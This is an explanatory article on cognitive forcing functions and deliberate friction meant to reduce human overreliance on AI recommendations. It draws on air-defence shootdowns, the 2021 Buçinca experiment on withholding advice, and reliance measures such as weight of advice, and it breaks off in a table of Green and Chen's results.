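# Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction against overreliance on AI recommendations

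## Why people accept wrong machine recommendations, and what a forcing function is

Decision-support systems are software that recommends an answer or action, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include a program that marks a suspected tumour on a scan and a military system that labels a radar track as hostile. People often accept wrong recommendations from these systems, including some that they would have judged correctly on their own. A cognitive forcing function is a step that designers add at the moment of decision to interrupt habitual acceptance and prompt analysis. Before accepting a recommendation, users may have to record their own answer, wait for the machine's, ask for it, or give reasons for accepting it. The idea began in product design, spread to medicine, and reached AI interfaces around 2021.

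### Two failures in air defence

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air and missile defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The soldiers sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had never loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The computer's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad, and the Tornado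 met them as it descended towards its airfield. The soldiers had about a minute to act, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Army also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that this largely automatic way of operating was suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war the crews were fighting. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over and around them. With that many friendly flights, the system was likely to misclassify at least one aircraft even if such errors were very rare.

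A less clear-cut case soon followed, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and a tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order was in effect an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. Nobody in this chain looked at a recommendation and accepted it. Hawley blames the Army for having trusted the system naively and prepared its crews badly. *Not by widgets alone*, in the Armed Forces Journal, quotes the general then in charge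 of air defence artillery as similarly worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with some 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the data tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system, to reconstruct what the crew could have seen. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its assigned airway and transmitted the code that the control tower had given it. But one operator had briefly picked up a different code, which may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground at the same airport. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced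 an F-14. Another operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own readout would have shown a climb. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had less than a minute for the final decision.

Why the operator saw a descent is still disputed. The head of US Central Command, in his endorsement of the investigation, favoured stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way ignores data that do not fit. *The Vicennes incident* explores the possibility that the airliner's computer-assigned track number was swapped with another aircraft's, so someone may have read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. The senior officers who reviewed the case also disagreed about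 how much the error mattered. The Central Command chief thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive.

Writers on military AI sometimes oversimplify the story. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of US Army cadets, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But the official investigation found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. The crew overrode correct data, but they had no correct recommendation to reject. Making them reconsider the machine's advice would therefore not have helped, because there was no advice to reconsider, whereas making an officer read out the altitude might have exposed the mistake. The Chairman similarly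 recommended that senior air-warfare officers confirm or refute important reports, above all those that arrive just before the captain fires.

### Counting the errors

Overreliance is accepting a wrong machine recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The Tornado shootdown is a case of overreliance. The Vincennes case resembles underreliance, although Aegis supplied data rather than a recommendation. Both terms describe behaviour, which an experimenter can count, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of decisions.

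Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, as when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose because the software proposed it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is the better guide. It is one cause of underreliance, but people also reject good advice because they overrate their own skill or misread the screen.

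Every recommendation that a user accepts or rejects falls into one of four cells:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | A: correct acceptance | B: underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | C: overreliance | D: correct rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user follows, C / (C + D). The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the user does not follow, B / (A + B). The two rates have different denominators, so one can fall while the other stays the same or rises. An error of omission fits into the table only if one counts a lack of output from the machine as a recommendation to do nothing.

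Suppose that a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and that a user who rejects a recommendation takes the other option. Four invented users might do as follows:

| User | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
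| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Selective | 72 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 84 |
| Wary | 60 | 3 | 15% | 25% | 77 |

The user who rejects every recommendation has an overreliance rate of zero but is wrong four times out of five. The wary user is a less extreme and more instructive case. This user follows far fewer wrong recommendations than the selective user but also makes fewer correct decisions, fewer even than someone who accepts everything unread. An experiment that reported only the fall in overreliance, from 40% to 15%, would make the change look like a clear success. The change may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation kills people and rejecting a right one wastes a few minutes. To judge that, we need to know how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often it occurs.

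Together, the overreliance and underreliance rates can show whether a user tells good advice from bad. Someone who accepts a fixed share *p* of recommendations regardless of content has an overreliance rate of *p* and an underreliance rate of 1 − *p*, which add up to 100%. Only a sum below 100% is evidence that the user can tell good advice from bad. The selective user's rates add up to 50% and the wary user's to 40%, so the wary user is slightly better at telling right from wrong, despite the lower score. Raees and Papangelis make the related point that a user who accepts everything performs well with an accurate system but is merely complying. They also warn that researchers cannot tell from a user's agreement with the machine what the user would have decided without it. Most of the studies in their review therefore split the decision into steps, so that researchers can compare the answers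 before and after the advice.

Accidents are a poor source for any of these rates, because an inquiry into a shootdown examines a single case from cell B or C and does not count the false tracks that other crews noticed and ignored.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate system makes fewer wrong recommendations, and its users have less reason to look for them.

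### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the trouble with explanations

The usual explanation for why people accept wrong machine recommendations is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring, so people use it rarely. Relying mostly on System 1 usually works well, because much expertise is quick pattern recognition. A doctor who reasoned through every sore throat from first principles would not have time to see all their patients. But heuristics fail in unusual cases that look ordinary.

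Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this account to AI advice. They started from disappointing results in earlier experiments on tasks such as choosing medical treatments, spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults. People with an AI system usually did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people made worse decisions on average than they would have without it.

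Systems often explain their recommendations so that users can check the reasons and catch bad recommendations, but checking takes work. Suppose a loan officer's screen recommends a refusal and cites two missed payments. To test that reason, the officer has to open the file, find out why the applicant missed the payments and decide whether they still matter. It is much easier to conclude that a system that gives reasons is probably competent. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people do roughly this, forming a general opinion of the system's competence and applying it to every case instead of weighing each recommendation. Some studies found that merely showing an explanation increased trust and overreliance. On this view, a better explanation will not help much by itself, because the user also needs a reason to read it.

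The account is plausible, but it leaves some cases out. In a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica suggested that the harder problems arise when people do reason deliberately, but from beliefs they follow as if on autopilot. That describes the crew of the Vincennes better than mental laziness does, since they were working hard but assumed that an F-14 was attacking them. The Tornado case fits the account poorly for a different reason. The battery had little view of the wider airspace because it lacked its own communications equipment, and the soldiers did make the check available to them, which got no response. More thought about the same display might have changed nothing, but a delay probably would have made a difference by giving the soldiers new evidence. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

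Jessica also proposed using forcing functions as a baseline, which does not depend on the theory. The improvement from simply interrupting people is an estimate of how much attention alone can achieve. A more elaborate aid, such as a new style of explanation, should have to improve decisions by more than that.

### From product design to the AI interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman popularised the term "forcing function" in *The Design of Everyday Things*, where he used it for a physical constraint that stops people from going on to the next step until they have dealt with the current one. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open, and a child-proof cap will not turn unless someone presses it down. Designers normally try to make a product easy to use without thought, but a forcing function deliberately makes that harder.

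Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, applied the idea of forcing functions to diagnosis in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking and proposes a remedy based on metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking. Doctors would learn strategies at three levels (universal, generic and specific), with the specific ones guarding against known pitfalls. Unlike the switch in a microwave door, these strategies depend on the doctor remembering to stop.

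Ten years later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) described forcing functions of varying strength. The strongest are absolute constraints, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody there can inject one by mistake. Fixed rules of the form "if this, then that" are in the middle, and gentle nudges are the weakest. The paper defines cognitive forcing functions as depending on the clinician to consciously step back and consider alternatives. It also notes that training people in cognitive forcing strategies had produced minor effects.

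Buçinca and colleagues define cognitive forcing functions as interventions at decision time that disrupt heuristic reasoning and so cause analytical thinking. Their medical examples are checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative. They built such steps into the screen that shows an AI recommendation, so users don't have to remember to take them, and compared three designs in an experiment. Unlike the door interlock on Norman's microwave, these steps cannot rule out the error. An interface can make users type an answer or wait, but they can type anything or stop paying attention during the wait.

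### What counts as a forcing function

Training happens beforehand and relies on memory at the critical moment, so it is weakest when people are busy or frightened. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. The two can still support each other, since a Patriot operator who has never practised on false alarms will gain little from a prompt to look for one.

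A warning appears at the right moment, but it doesn't require the user to do anything. "The system is 60% confident" is useful information, but a user in a hurry can ignore it and carry on. The warning becomes a forcing function if the user must state what would have to be true for the system to be wrong.

Friction, the broadest term, means any deliberate addition of time or effort to an interaction. Cognitive forcing functions are one kind of friction. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, define friction more narrowly as resistance that encourages reflection, and distinguish it from mere barriers to use. Designers cannot always tell in advance which of the two they have built. After the Tornado shootdown, for example, commanders hoped the standby order would prompt a second look at a track before firing, but the extra step only required someone to bring the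 launchers to ready, which someone did. La Rosa and Beretta add that forcing functions may be useless or even harmful when time is short.

Designers have tried three kinds of forcing function on AI recommendations. In a commit-first design, the user records an answer before seeing the machine's and may then revise it. A delaying or withholding design shows the recommendation only after a fixed wait (delayed display) or when the user asks for it (on-request display). A justification requirement makes the user give reasons, name assumptions or consider an alternative before accepting the recommendation.

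Doctors had versions of all three before AI advice was common. Croskerry and colleagues mention emergency physicians who don't read the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient, surgical teams that plan a time-out in the operating room, and experiments in which people did better when they knew they would have to justify their answers. They found no published example of the first habit, which is the most similar to the commit-first design.

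## The 2021 experiment that compared three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs against the usual design, in which the AI's recommendation and explanation appear at once. As they expected, forcing improved decisions when the AI was wrong. They expected this to improve decisions overall, but it did not. They also expected people to dislike the designs that worked best, but the evidence for this is weaker than some later accounts suggest.

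### The task and the simulated AI

Judges and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit, so the researchers chose a task that anyone can attempt. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, and its replacement from another list of about ten. A participant who guessed would find the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and the right pair about 1%. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than any other, so the choice of what to remove had a clear answer.

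For the second choice, the researchers had to define the best replacement. They took the flavour molecules of 936 ingredients from a database and measured the similarity of two ingredients, with sets of molecules *A* and *B*, as

F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Flavour similarity is the number of molecules the two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either. For each ingredient in a photograph, the researchers took the ten most similar alternatives and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. A replacement that removes 80% of the carbohydrate but has a flavour similarity of 20% scores 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

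The researchers scripted the simulated AI's recommendations to control how often errors occurred and what kind they were. In each block of twelve scored questions, nine recommendations were right, making the simulated AI 75% accurate. In every error, the AI supposedly failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient in the photograph, so it proposed replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrate, which had little to remove. The screen also listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so an attentive participant could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that rice was on the plate but not on the list.

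### Six versions of the screen

| Condition | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two menus |
| Explanation | The recognised ingredients and the top four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each |
| Explanation with confidence | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On-request display | The same advice as in the explanation condition, but only after pressing a button |
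| Commit-first design | No advice until the participant had answered, then the advice and a chance to change the answer |
| Delayed display | A message that the AI was processing the image, for 30 seconds, then the advice |

The two explanation conditions represent ordinary practice, and the last three rows are the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues expected each one to work for a different reason. They thought people who ask for advice would be more willing to read the explanation. People who have already answered would be curious about why the AI disagrees with them. People who have to wait would form a guess in the meantime and then check whether the explanation supports it.

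None of these conditions required users to give reasons or consider an alternative, although some later papers describe the experiment as if one did. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, say it showed that overreliance fell when users had to consider why the AI might be wrong. The experiment provides evidence only about temporarily withholding advice.

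The researchers recruited 260 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. Participants earned $2.50 for a session that took 15 minutes on average, and the best performer in each of three batches earned another $3. The researchers excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate, and 12 more who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. The remaining 199 each completed two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. There were nine designs, including the three exploratory ones, so about 44 people saw each design if the numbers were roughly even.

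Excluding the 49 was reasonable, since none of them got any question right, but it may have made the no-AI group look slightly better than it was. People who carelessly accept the AI's recommendations stay in the sample because they never pick something that isn't on the plate, as people who click carelessly without AI often do.

### When the AI was wrong

The results are clearest for the first choice, finding the right ingredient. The percentages below are averages, which the researchers adjusted because each person saw two designs. "Immediate advice" combines the two explanation conditions, and "forcing" combines the three forcing designs.

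| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003). The share of other wrong answers hardly changed, so right answers rose by about as much as overreliance fell. People who rejected the AI's ingredient mostly seem to have found the one it had missed. If forcing had only made them suspicious, they might have picked another wrong ingredient instead.

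Even so, when the AI's advice was wrong, people with forcing did much worse than people with no AI, who found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Immediate advice lowered accuracy on these questions by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. Meal quality followed the same pattern, with the average swap on these questions removing 24% of the carbohydrate when people worked alone, 11% with forcing and 3% with immediate advice.

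The gap between 27% and 49% is a particular problem for the commit-first design, because its users had to answer before they saw any advice and so should have started out about as accurate as people with no AI. Unless they ended up far more accurate than users of the other two forcing designs, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient at first and then abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

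The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs in performance or ratings. With about 44 people per design and three wrong recommendations per person, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference, so the result is weak evidence that the designs are equally good. The designs may also reduce overreliance in different ways. Someone who never pressed the button in the on-request condition was in effect working without AI, so some of the fall in overreliance may come from people who never saw the wrong advice rather than people who saw it and rejected it.

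The effect on overreliance is also less secure for the complete decision, in which participants had to choose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing significantly raised correct decisions, from 3% to 9%. But overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, which was not a significant difference. This is partly because the measure was stricter. Participants who removed the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice, but chose a different replacement from the one it recommended, were counted as making a human error rather than overrelying. The choice of ingredient is a better test of whether people noticed what the AI had missed, but it is the only part of the task for which the results support the claim that forcing reduced overreliance.

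### Why the overall scores were the same

Over all twelve questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% of the time with immediate advice. Since forcing helped considerably on the three questions with wrong advice, it must have hurt a little on the other nine. The size of the loss follows from the published figures. If *a* is accuracy over all questions, *w* is accuracy on the quarter with wrong advice and *r* is accuracy on the three quarters with right advice, then

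a = ¾r + ¼w, and so r = (4a − w) / 3

With forcing, *r* is (4 × 57 − 27) / 3, or about 67%. With immediate advice, it is (4 × 56 − 8) / 3, or about 72%. The same calculation gives about 40% for people with no AI, so correct advice helped both groups a lot, but helped the forcing group slightly less.

These figures are calculated from adjusted averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the five-point difference. If the averages are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of roughly four points, based on the standard errors they reported. The true drop in performance from forcing on questions where the AI gave good advice could therefore be zero or well above five points.

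Taken at face value, the results mean that forcing added a little more than half a correct answer per participant on the three questions in each block where the AI gave bad advice, and removed a little less than half on the other nine. These effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often. With a more accurate AI and the same effects per question, forcing would reduce the total number of correct answers.

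When the AI's recommendation was right, anyone who picked the wrong ingredient had rejected good advice, so underreliance was about 33% with forcing and 28% without. Underreliance and overreliance add up to 81% with forcing and 92% without, and the sum would be 100% if people accepted good and bad advice equally often. By this measure, forcing improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, even though it did not improve their scores. It also made them more reluctant to take any advice. They chose the AI's ingredient on about 62% of all questions, compared with 70% among people who received advice immediately.

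That reluctance lowered their scores. The AI was right 75% of the time, and both groups scored well below that. A participant who accepted every ingredient the AI proposed would have scored 75%, so people could only do worse than the AI by rejecting right recommendations. The forcing group did this about three times in every nine. Overreliance therefore cannot explain the shortfall, although Buçinca and colleagues partly attribute it to that.

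Overreliance does help to explain why people failed to do *better* than the AI. They would have scored about 87% if they had accepted every correct recommendation and, where the AI was wrong, done as well as people working without it. But they would have had to know which recommendations to reject. Someone who couldn't tell would have scored highest by accepting them all.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe this as a general problem in research on AI advice. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI, they have apparently relied on it too little, yet researchers who count accepted errors often conclude that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose to measure reliance only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and to compare it with how often a rational decision-maker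 would follow the AI in those cases. They then distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. In these terms, forcing seems to have helped people choose better when to follow the AI, but also to have made them follow it too rarely.

### What participants thought of the designs

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

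| Statement | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing | Forcing against immediate advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Significant |
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | Not significant |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | Not significant |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | Not significant |

People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. They trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. They did not find the task any harder, which is surprising if forcing works by making people think harder. Perhaps the extra effort was small, or perhaps people did not count the effort of checking the AI when asked how hard the task was.

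The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in ratings or in performance. According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but this claim rests on correlations rather than a comparison of the designs. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse. People who found the task more difficult tended to do better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right.

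These correlations could arise even if forcing had no effect on how much people liked the system. Participants rated the system at the end of each block, after some had noticed that the AI kept missing the most obvious item on the plate. Those participants had good reason to trust it less and hesitate to use it again, so their low ratings could reflect the errors they caught rather than annoyance with the interface.

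On average, participants were mildly favourable towards the interventions, and they preferred the forcing designs to working without AI. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, nevertheless reports that they "disliked" the interventions. Later experiments are more informative about whether people dislike forcing.

### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

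Need for cognition is a stable personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. They worried that forcing might mostly help people who already had an advantage. Overall, people high in need for cognition found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the others.

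The last row of this table comes from the same formula as before, so it too is a calculation from adjusted averages.

| | High need for cognition: immediate advice | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate advice | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose some other wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
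| AI right: found the right ingredient (derived) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |

The paper concludes that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more. Their overreliance fell by 20 points, a significant drop, while the 13-point drop among the others was not significant. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete decisions that were correct from 2% to 11% in the high group, a significant increase, and from 3% to about 6% in the low group, which was not significant.

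But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, describes this inference as a common mistake in applied research. The right test compares the two effects directly, which the paper does not report doing. Judging from the standard errors, the high group gained about six points more than the other group on the complete decision, with a standard error of about four. The two groups gained almost equally in finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Forcing may well help people who enjoy thinking more than it helps others, but this experiment is only weak evidence for that.

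With immediate advice, people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, followed wrong recommendations more often than the others, 77% of the time against 50%. This less noticed result fits poorly with the idea that people accept bad advice to avoid effort. They also followed more of the right recommendations. People low in need for cognition rejected a lot of advice of both kinds, and often replaced it with a wrong answer of their own. Some of them may have been clicking through without reading the advice, in which case their low overreliance didn't reflect better judgment. Jessica warned that stories about a small nudge with a big effect can hide the different reasons people have for being thoughtless, and these two groups may be an example.

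Forcing also affected the two groups' ratings differently. Among people high in need for cognition, it significantly lowered trust, from 3.89 to 3.56, and willingness to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. Among people low in need for cognition, trust stayed at 3.93 and willingness to use the system did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this second group might therefore benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that these participants paid too little attention to the interface to mind it.

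### How far the results apply

The researchers acknowledge that they tested a single task with little at stake. They are somewhat confident that the results will generalise, because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts and are subject to biases. This is a good reason to expect overreliance among experts, but a weaker reason to expect the same remedies to work for them, since an expert's shortcuts may rest on years of experience and a 30-second pause may not override them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of a more serious task, psychiatric judgments of violence risk, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants.

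The payment scheme may also have affected the results. Participants earned a fixed sum, so thinking longer lowered their hourly pay. With delayed display, a full block of 13 questions included six and a half minutes of waiting, and sessions averaged 15 minutes. A professional who is responsible for the outcome has more reason to check the advice, but may also have less time. Each participant used a given design for only 13 questions, including a practice question, so the experiment could not show whether the effect wears off.

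The use of invented errors is the most serious limit on applying the results to air defence or targeting. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, all for the same reason, and the photograph on the screen held the evidence needed to correct them. People without AI found the right answer about half the time. Forcing could help because a participant who stopped to look could see the missing ingredient. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable picture. The experiment did not test forcing when errors are rare and varied, or when the user has no independent evidence to look at.

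The researchers inferred that people were thinking because their answers improved, but better answers could have other causes, such as people not asking for the advice. Learning is a more direct sign of thought, since people who work through an explanation should remember some of it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes nutrition experiments that looked for such learning, including one in which participants saw an explanation but no recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. People did not seem to learn from a recommendation with an explanation, but an explanation alone did help them learn, apparently because they had to work out the answer themselves.

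The 2021 experiment is also relevant to how researchers test explanations. They often use a proxy task, such as asking people to predict an AI's recommendation from its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that this resembles a strong forcing function, because nobody can do the task without reading the explanation. Explanations that seem helpful in such a test may therefore help much less when people are making decisions and can ignore the explanations.

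Because forcing adds effort to every decision but helps only with some, the researchers proposed using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the outcome. Their 2026 paper tests a broader version of this idea on a different task, prescribing exercise to fictitious patients. A program chose the type of help for each decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made significantly more accurate decisions when the program was optimized for accuracy than when they always received a recommendation with an explanation. Showing advice only on request had a weakness in the data used to train the program, because people low in need for cognition seldom asked for it.

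## Committing to a judgment before seeing the machine's answer

The 2021 experiment was too small to distinguish the effects of the commit-first design, in which users answer before they see the machine's answer, from those of showing the machine's answer after a delay or on request. Other researchers have studied the order of advice on its own, in some cases with practising doctors. Answering first tends to weaken the machine's influence, whether the machine is right or wrong. Whether that improves decisions depends largely on what people do when the machine's answer differs from their own.

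### The five steps

A radiologist using a commit-first system would go through these steps:

1. The screen shows the X-ray and hides the machine's answer.
2. The radiologist records an answer, such as "no fracture", and perhaps a confidence rating.
3. The screen reveals the machine's answer.
4. If the two answers differ, the screen flags the disagreement.
5. The radiologist keeps or changes the first answer, and the system stores both versions.

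Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the machine as advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical experimental version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction and explanation, picked out the features the AI had highlighted to prove they had read the explanation, and gave a final prediction with a new confidence rating.

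Much of the evidence on overreliance comes from experiments in which people answer before seeing advice, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. If answering first reduces overreliance, these studies may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in products that show the machine's answer immediately.

### Why answering first might help

The machine's answer can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Someone who sees "fracture" first may search for the fracture instead of examining the whole image. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes recommendations as a "moving anchor". The recommendations made users more willing to say yes but no better at telling the cases apart, and this change was not visible in overall performance figures. Answering before seeing the recommendation keeps it from influencing the first answer,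 but it can still influence the final one.

It also preserves a second judgment, which is valuable if the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose that both estimate a number without bias, that each has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of their estimates is then

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If a person's estimate and the machine's are each typically off by 10 and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is typically off by about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.5, and if the correlation is 1, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. People who have already seen the machine's estimate are likely to repeat some of its errors, which raises the correlation.

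Users who answer first can also see which cases to recheck, because they can see where the machine disagrees with them. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the person in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, which will include 8 of the machine's 10 errors. A user with time to recheck only about a quarter of the cases should recheck these. But the machine is right in the other 18, so disagreement alone is not a reason to prefer one's own answer.

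### Measuring how far people move

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure the machine's influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a defendant will miss a court date, then sees the machine's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.25, so the judge moved a quarter of the way toward the machine's estimate. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, a weight of 1 means the user adopted it completely, and a negative weight means the user moved away from it.

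The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it cannot show whether the judge was right to move that far toward the machine's estimate. If 40% of similar defendants miss their court dates, the judge should have ignored the machine, and if 80% do, the judge should have moved much further. An average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the machine's answer and when half the people ignore the machine and half copy it.

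The measure becomes unreliable when the first answer and the advice are close, because the divisor is then near zero. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, left out 112 of their 500 cases for this reason when they calculated a similar measure. If the first answer and the advice are identical, the weight cannot be calculated. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes cases where the two match when measuring reliance in yes-or-no decisions.

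Calculating weight of advice also requires a person's first answer, which an ordinary interface never collects. Green and Chen's participants saw the advice immediately, so the researchers substituted the average prediction of people who saw no advice. This allows a rough comparison between interfaces, but it treats all participants as if they had started from the same prediction.

### Experiments that changed the order

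Green and Chen had 554 online participants predict how likely defendants were to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who did still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and seeing the score raised their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones. The experiment did not vary whether participants saw the score before or after making their own prediction.

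In a follow-up by the same two researchers, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged whether borrowers would default. Each prediction's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so a perfect prediction scored 1.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Commit-first: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Commit-first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
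| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

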